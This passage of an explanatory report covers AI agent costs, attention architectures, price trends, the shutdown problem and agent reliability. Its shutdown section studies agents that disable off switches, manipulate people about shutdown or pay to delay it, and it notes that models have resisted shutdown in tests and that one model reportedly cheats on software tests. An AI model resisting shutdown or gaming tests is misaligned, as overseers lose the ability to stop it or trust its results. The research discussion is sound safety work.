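With both harnesses, the run with the most reasoning was the cheapest and the run with no reasoning was the most expensive. Presumably a model that reasons more before it acts needs fewer moves, and every move requires another call with its own input. The adapter saved money because the model could reuse its earlier reasoning. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning level, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

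If each run covered all 55 semi-private games once, the headline runs cost about $475 a game on the Standard harness and $342 on the adapter. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. On that basis, Astra with the adapter cost 27 times as much per game as a person's attempt, or 19 times as much as a completed game including the $5 bonus.

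These ratios overstate the machine's disadvantage in one respect, because a person's attempt often fails. Paying the ten people who tried each game cost about $128 before bonuses, so Astra cost less than three times as much as the whole panel.

In another respect the ratios favor the machine, because the fee mostly pays for a person's time, and the thinking itself uses very little energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity is worth about 0.067 cents a game. That figure is not directly comparable with Astra's bill, which also covers chips, buildings and staff. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the model and of raising and educating the person.

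Much cheaper systems can do part of the task. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which allows one graphics processor for nine hours and no internet access. Renting that processor for nine hours costs tens of dollars. The competition uses different hidden games, so the score isn't strictly comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent, but it suggests that the later points are by far the most expensive.

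### Designs that compare fewer tokens

Caching and summaries leave the transformer unchanged. Other designs reduce the work of attention, usually by comparing each token with fewer earlier tokens or by storing less about each one.

Sparse attention selects which comparisons to make. In September 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, a model in which a small, fast component scores all the earlier tokens. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At 131,072 tokens, that is one in 64. The small component still scores every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation still grows with the square of the length, but each of these comparisons takes far less computation than one in the main attention. The model also has to keep the whole cache, since any earlier token might be among the 2,048 selected for a later token.

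DeepSeek trained the new model to be as comparable as possible with its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, which used full attention. Both scored 85.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score fell from 21.7 to 19.8 per cent, but on a test of web browsing it rose from 38.5 to 40.1. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half at the same time.

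Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache. Each head instead keeps a table *S* of fixed size and updates it after every token:

*S* ← *S* + *k vᵀ*.

Here *k* is the token's key, *v* is its value and *k vᵀ* is the table made by multiplying each number in *k* by each number in *v*. Multiplying a later query by *S* retrieves a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. If each key and value has 128 numbers, *S* has 128 × 128 entries and takes up as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens, however long the text is.

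The table can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, because a space of 128 dimensions has only that many mutually perpendicular directions. Beyond that limit, retrieving one value also brings back parts of others, a drawback called interference. State-space models such as Mamba similarly have a fixed-size memory, whose older contents fade at a rate that depends on the input. Google's Hope design had this problem when it ran without attention, and found the right item in a long text far less often than a transformer did.

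Most developers therefore use hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, has three linear layers for each layer of full attention. Moonshot reported that this reduces the cache by up to 75 per cent and makes writing up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. When both were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 84.3 on a set of long-text tasks and the version with full attention scored 81.3. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, also from 2025, replace most attention layers with Mamba layers. Nvidia reported that they ran up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size, with similar or better accuracy. That comparison was less controlled, because other companies had trained the transformers on different data.

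MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of a large model it released in January 2025, but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its researchers said that hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning in larger models. They also found that the software for linear attention was less mature, which made the theoretical savings hard to achieve in practice.

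There is also a theoretical reason to expect some loss. In 2024, Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved that the time needed to find the two most similar documents in a large collection must grow at least nearly as fast as the square of the collection's size, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. A transformer can do this task because attention compares everything with everything. The result covers any architecture that avoids quadratic running time, but only for tasks that depend on so many comparisons, unlike checking a contract for a renewal date.

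### Accuracy over long inputs

A model that can accept a million tokens may still use them poorly. In the usual test, the model must find a "needle", such as an odd sentence, hidden in a long text. Current leading models are very good at this. On a harder version from OpenAI with eight needles, which OpenAI ran itself, Astra scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million, according to Willison.

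Cheaper models have not caught up with more expensive ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but scored only 41.3 per cent on long-context recall. A low price per token may therefore be misleading for an agent that must remember a long history.

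Finding a passage is also easier than reasoning with it. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models on questions that shared almost no words with the relevant sentence, so the models couldn't rely on matching words and had to make a connection. With 32,000 tokens of text, most of the models scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. The same year, Yufeng Du and colleagues found that longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when a model finds the right passage. When they padded short problems with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by between 14 and 85 per cent, although the models could still recite the relevant part. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space.

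All those models are now old, and Astra's needle scores suggest that the problem has shrunk. It probably persists, since Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long documents. If extra text still makes reasoning worse, a good summary can improve an agent's work as well as reduce its cost.

### How fast prices are falling

The cost can be measured per token, which is simplest, or per task. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts the input price of GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in 2020 and that of Luna at $1 in 2026, so the price roughly halved each year. However, the newest flagship models can be more expensive than the ones they replace. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needs fewer tokens, and TNW reports that a task at maximum effort costs only 75 per cent more.

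A fairer measure accounts for the quality of the model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined more than 21,000 posted prices with a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead released better models at similar prices. The price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year, although the statistical uncertainty is large. That price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

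But models differ greatly in how many tokens they use to get the results customers want. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time. They estimated that, for the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been the year before, from April 2024 to November 2025. They attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To isolate the effect of competition, they looked at models with downloadable weights, which have thin profit margins because any company can run them.

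*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found an even faster decline across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to get 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level. By mid-2026, Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

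That pace is fastest for new abilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of achieving a record score falls by about 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Sustained for a year, those rates would cut the cost by factors of about 75 and 5. A likely reason for the faster early decline is that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, so part of the decline would come from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computation.

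Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rose between three- and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They associated roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending. Any given score still gets cheaper to reach, but developers spend more to reach higher ones.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, contains both trends. Reaching a given score has become much cheaper. But for any one question, a fully correct answer now costs more than it did before 2026, because answers have grown longer faster than tokens have become cheaper. The cost also rises steeply near the top:

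| Score | Cost of all 150 answers |
|---|---|
| About 88% | Under $3 |
| About 95% | About $8 |
| About 98.5% | About $28 |

Some of the largest price drops do not mean that computation became cheaper by the same factor. Vahdati and colleagues report that the cost of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 with o3 to about $12 with GPT-5.2. The saving to the customer is real, but much of it came from the later system making far fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle.

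Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. One of his three series fell by 0.48 a year on a logarithmic scale, another rose by 0.79, and the margins of error for all three included zero change. The main reason is that he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume it had been the same in earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's estimate. The result therefore neither contradicts nor supports the 13-fold decline.

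### Will the high bills last?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks rising costs could hold back the use of AI agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he starts from the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially, but Ord points out that the headline figures ignore cost. He therefore divided an agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a wage.

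He read the rates off a METR chart of how each model's performance improves with spending. For every model, extra money buys less as tasks approach the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour, about the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical task length and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, which suggests that employers will not be able to afford each new ability when it first appears.

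Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and its prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated them from an older model. The models are also well behind the systems of late 2026. But Ord's central point does not depend on the exact figures. Reinforcement learning often improves a model by enabling it to use longer outputs, and customers pay for those outputs each time they use the model.

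Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden is temporary. Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, so he could not show how quickly an older ability gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At a faster rate of tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

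Developers achieve this partly by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that such models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on real work may be smaller than on benchmarks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to be good general agents, however well they are trained.

Ord's measure is better for predicting when employers will start to use the newest agents. Epoch's matters more for whether AGI is affordable in the long run, because AGI has to match a person's abilities, which stay fixed while the cost of matching them falls. If the first AGI cost 100 times a human wage and the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, it would fall to the wage in two to three years. That estimate assumes that a rate measured on exam-style questions also applies to long office projects, for which there is little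 data, as Zhu's attempt shows.

Prices also depend on how many customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand from agents with long contexts may push up the price of the best models, while ordinary users move to smaller ones. However, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI memory shipped through 2027 could run only 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, but billions on efficient open models.

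## Why is a dependable off switch hard to design?

An employer who runs an AI agent for weeks needs a way to stop it when something goes wrong. A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings a failing system to a harmless condition, called a safe state. On a train, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts, the brakes come on. This works because a stopped train is nearly always harmless. An aircraft in flight has no safe state. Cutting its engines would make things worse, so designers duplicate the vital parts to keep it flying until it can land.

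A chatbot can stop in mid-sentence without hurting anyone, but some agents are harder to stop safely. If an agent moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new computer system stops halfway, some prescriptions may be in neither system. If it continues to a safe stopping point, staff have to rely for another hour on a machine they no longer trust. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is constructing a building. Halting all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished structure would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

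Databases partly solve this problem with transactions, which either finish completely or leave no trace. But an agent can't undo a payment or an email as cleanly. A train's designer knows in advance what the train will be doing when it fails, whereas a general agent could be doing almost anything, so it may have to work out the safe state itself, just when its judgement is in doubt. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) avoids this difficulty by counting only harmless shutdowns as safe, which leaves designers to find out which ones are harmless.

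### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Even if the safe state is clear, the agent has to let people put it in that state. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive its programmers, and it must ensure that people can stop any new agents it creates. If its switch breaks, it should repair the switch or at least report the fault.

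An agent with a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its average score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so a program that maximises its expected score will disable the switch if it can. A coffee machine has no way to do this. The problem arises only when a system is general enough that its options include tampering with its own code or talking people out of pressing the button.

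Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. In the coffee example, a penalty of more than 0.1 for disabling the switch would be enough to outweigh that benefit. Soares and colleagues doubt that such penalties are dependable, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods it doesn't cover, such as distracting the person who would press the button. They would rather remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown.

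### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to whether the detonation happens.

An agent is indifferent to its shutdown button only if it values being shut down exactly as much as finishing its job. Suppose finishing is worth 10 to the agent, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button first. If shutdown is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average, so the agent does better by blocking it, even if that lowers its total from 10 to 9. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

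The agent's prospects change as it works, so a fixed reward for shutdown will not stay in balance. Soares and colleagues analysed a version that adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

E[*N*] − E[*S*],

where E[*N*] is the value the agent expects to achieve if nobody presses the button, and E[*S*] is the shutdown reward it expects if somebody does. Both outcomes are then worth the same on average, whatever the agent does beforehand. They proved that this agent shuts down on command and will not accept even a small loss in its normal work merely to change the chance of a press.

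Unfortunately, the agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Its own switch may work perfectly, but if it writes control software for cranes, it will not spend even a minute adding a stop function for them, because the correction makes up for anything it would lose by shutting down badly.

The agent can also gain from what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching it has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without shutdown rises to 10, and the correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. An agent that couldn't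 reach its button might commit itself to causing damage after bad news, so that people would press it.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about consequences might correct this second fault. They considered the missing stop functions harder to fix, because an agent ordered to preserve its switch above all else could spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that the switch works.

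*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose final goal is to be off, and which does tasks for people only because they will switch it off in return. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down and do no harm. But people would have to keep the switch out of its reach to get any work from it, and it might then manipulate them into using the switch. The paper argues that this danger is not very serious, but how serious it is depends on how well people can resist threats from a capable agent.

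### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want has a better reason to leave its off switch alone, because it can learn about what they want from someone's decision to use it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this idea with a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

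Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

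0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | *e* is below 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | *e* is below 5% |

In this example, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. As it grows more confident, it tolerates less human error, and a robot that is certain will ignore anyone who is not perfect. Ignoring a person can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is confident and wrong will also ignore people who try to switch it off.

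Designers cannot make an off switch dependable by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a general agent would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed under several models of human error that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases in which the robot and the person each know things the other doesn't. The robot may then avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, because it has information the person lacks.

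The robot also has to learn the right thing from what people do. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is unsure how to maximise people's inner satisfaction and discovers that drugs produce a lot of it. Its programmers would recognise a mistake in its goal and try to stop it, but the agent would treat their attempt as an obstacle to satisfying people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, not about whether satisfaction is the right aim.

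### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asked which features of an agent's preferences make a dependable off switch hard to design. "Preferences" here refers only to what the agent would choose, not to any feeling. Thornley proved three theorems about agents that could interfere with their own shutdown button.

The first theorem says that an agent will try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses it, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favours better chances of what it prefers and has no objection to tampering with the button as such. Training could instil such an objection, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident it was strong and general enough.

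According to the second theorem, an agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually care whether the button is pressed. An agent might, for example, discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in a run of either length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or value them exactly equally, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For instance, if a short run with three facts is exactly as good as a long run with two, a long run with three must be better than both. The agent therefore has a preference about when it stops in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

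Patience makes an agent useful for long jobs, but the third theorem shows that a more patient agent will also give up more to avoid or cause shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover four facts today and eight tomorrow than five on each day. If it also prefers five facts on each day to five today followed by shutdown, it must prefer four today and eight tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown. It would then give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An agent that preferred shutdown would make a similar sacrifice to bring it about.

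### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would prefer five facts to four when both runs have the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contains. This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because adding a fact to one would not make the agent prefer it. The agent chooses between such runs at random.

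Thornley argues that, in an uncertain world, an agent like this would act as if it could not change its chances of shutdown. Suppose it can discover five facts if someone stops it early and ten if it runs to the end, with an even chance of each. If it blocked the button, it would discover one fact fewer in either case, but its chance of reaching the end would rise to 99 per cent.

| Option | Facts if stopped early | Facts if it runs to the end | Average number of facts |
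|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Block the button | 4 | 9 | 8.95 |

An ordinary agent chooses by the last column, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the results for each length separately and leaves the button alone, because blocking it makes the result worse at both lengths. The argument assumes that tampering uses up resources, which it usually does because it takes time or computation.

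Nobody can simply write such preferences into a neural network, so Thornley and his collaborators devised a way to train them. An agent repeatedly collects coins in the same small grid, where it can press a button to delay its shutdown. In each run, the training program multiplies its reward by

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where *i* is the number of the run, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen the same length and *k* is the number of lengths available. With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen four long runs in a row gets 0.81 times the normal reward for a fifth, but 1.23 times the normal reward for a short one. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, showed that simple agents could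 learn this.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the method on neural networks in unfamiliar grids and on a language model that chose from written options. They scored each system on how evenly it chose between lengths (neutrality) and how well it did for the length it chose (usefulness), with a maximum score of 1 on each.

| System | Neutrality | Usefulness |
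|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in grids | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 1.0 |

An agent that chose one of the lengths about 79 per cent of the time would have a neutrality score of 0.75. The networks were 11 to 18 per cent more useful than networks with ordinary training, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

A later summary of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test closer to the real problem, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards. This is encouraging for a situation the models had not trained on, but the remaining probabilities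 are still too high for a dependable off switch.

Thorstad's main objection to the remedy is that it makes agents less capable. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run 100. An agent that always prolongs its run collects 100 coins, while a perfectly neutral one averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure doesn't count the coins it lost by stopping early. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of "useful". They rejected that measure because an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer runs, the preference they want to remove.

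*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches, treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine has to learn what a person wants. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

### How much of this applies to language models?

The theorems describe ideal agents with consistent preferences. A language model may choose differently when someone rewords a question or reorders the options, so researchers cannot use the theorems to predict what it will do. But an inconsistent agent may still resist shutdown some of the time. Reinforcement learning may also make models more like these ideal agents, since it rewards finished tasks and an interrupted attempt may get no reward.

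In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theory to trained systems. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For every goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards creates another that favours staying active in some state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, at most about one goal in ten will favour shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future.

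Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what holds for most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. Both objections are persuasive for language models, which learn from text full of human ideas about obedience and harm, but they do not show that what a model has learned will hold in every unusual case.

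Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or simply care about obeying. So the theorem doesn't make resistance inevitable. But people need an off switch most when an agent's values or judgement have gone wrong, and a switch that relies on the same values and judgement could fail at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

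Some leading models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist it when a catastrophe was at stake.

### Could a program check that an agent is harmless?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is safe to switch on. Their proof builds on Turing's result about whether programs stop. This limit matters because, if nobody can be sure that an agent will accept shutdown, it might be safer to check it before switching it on.

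A program could be written to safely simulate another program and then harm people if, and only if, that other program stops. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops by examining the program built to simulate it. Turing proved that no program can do this for every program, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about confining powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Developers can instead use a checker that answers "safe" or "don't know" and run only the programs it approves. They can also build systems that are easier to check. For example, a program whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times always stops, as does a language model with an output limit.

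Checking is still difficult. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. An agent that can write and run its own software could also run arbitrary programs, so the checker would have to cover those too. Developers may therefore have to give up some versatility to get a system they can check.

### What formal verification can prove

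Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. One way to apply it to a neural network is to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit can produce. These ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, if two units always produce the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that considers only their separate ranges allows any difference from −1 to 1. Exact methods track such relationships, but may have to consider every combination of units being on or off, about 2 × 10^90 combinations for 300 units.

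In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford found a way to avoid examining most of these combinations. They verified properties of 300-unit networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, such as that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that small changes to a particular picture will not change its label.

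In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. No comparable proof appears to exist for the general behaviour of a leading language model. Size is one reason, but a proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Engineers can describe an approaching aircraft with a few numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "harms no one" that covers everything a general agent might do. AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean may make such a statement easier to prove, but Lean cannot check whether the statement captures what people mean by harm.

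Verification is more practical for the software around the model. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Developers could build on software like this to ensure that a stop command always halts an agent's process on a particular computer, provided the hardware works. The proof would not cover copies of the agent on other machines, prevent the agent from persuading staff not to use the command, or make it safe to stop the agent halfway through a job. Developers still check the model's own behaviour mainly by testing, which can miss rare failures.

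## How could anyone show that a general system almost never fails?

A few hundred tests can show that a system usually works, but showing that it almost never fails is much harder. People expect that level of reliability from brakes, medical equipment and most other machines that can kill. Even in office work, a system that usually works may not be enough. If an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month and gets 99 per cent of them right, someone still has to find and correct 100 mistakes.

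### How errors add up over a long task

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of failure. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the half-life is *H*, the length at which it succeeds with probability *p* is

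*H* × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5.

With a half-life of 16 hours, a system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, 99 per cent on tasks of 14 minutes and 99.9 per cent on tasks of 1.4 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the task length by ten.

Like LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, this model suits an agent that rarely recovers from a mistake. It also explains why an agent that can complete one day's work may not complete two. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both.

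METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, do not fit a constant failure rate well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts its horizon at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent success, but at only 3 hours 6 minutes for 80 per cent. A constant failure rate would make the 80 per cent horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50 per cent one, which is about 5.2 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80 per cent figure as 4 hours, still well short of that. Earlier models showed the same pattern. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that their 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent ones. Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts.

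Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. In this curve, the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*k*],

where *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better.

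The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table below assumes a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours. The last two curves also pass through METR's 80 per cent figure.

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |

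Ord found that the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ 20-fold at 99 per cent, and called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. In a set of 228 tasks, three impossible ones would keep even a perfect agent below 99 per cent.

### Does the failure rate really fall?

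*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot settle whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 27 per cent lower on four-hour tasks than on the very shortest. The success rate drops by another 20 per cent between four and eight hours, and by 14 per cent between eight and twelve. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks by then and its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

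METR's data suggest a mixture of this kind. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts help to distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task does. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises within a task.

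When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear signs of a falling rate. In the older data, five leading models showed signs of a rising rate, which is what compounding errors would produce. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which can't be confirmed from the data. A better experiment would run the same task at several lengths.

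### Why the long horizons are uncertain

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

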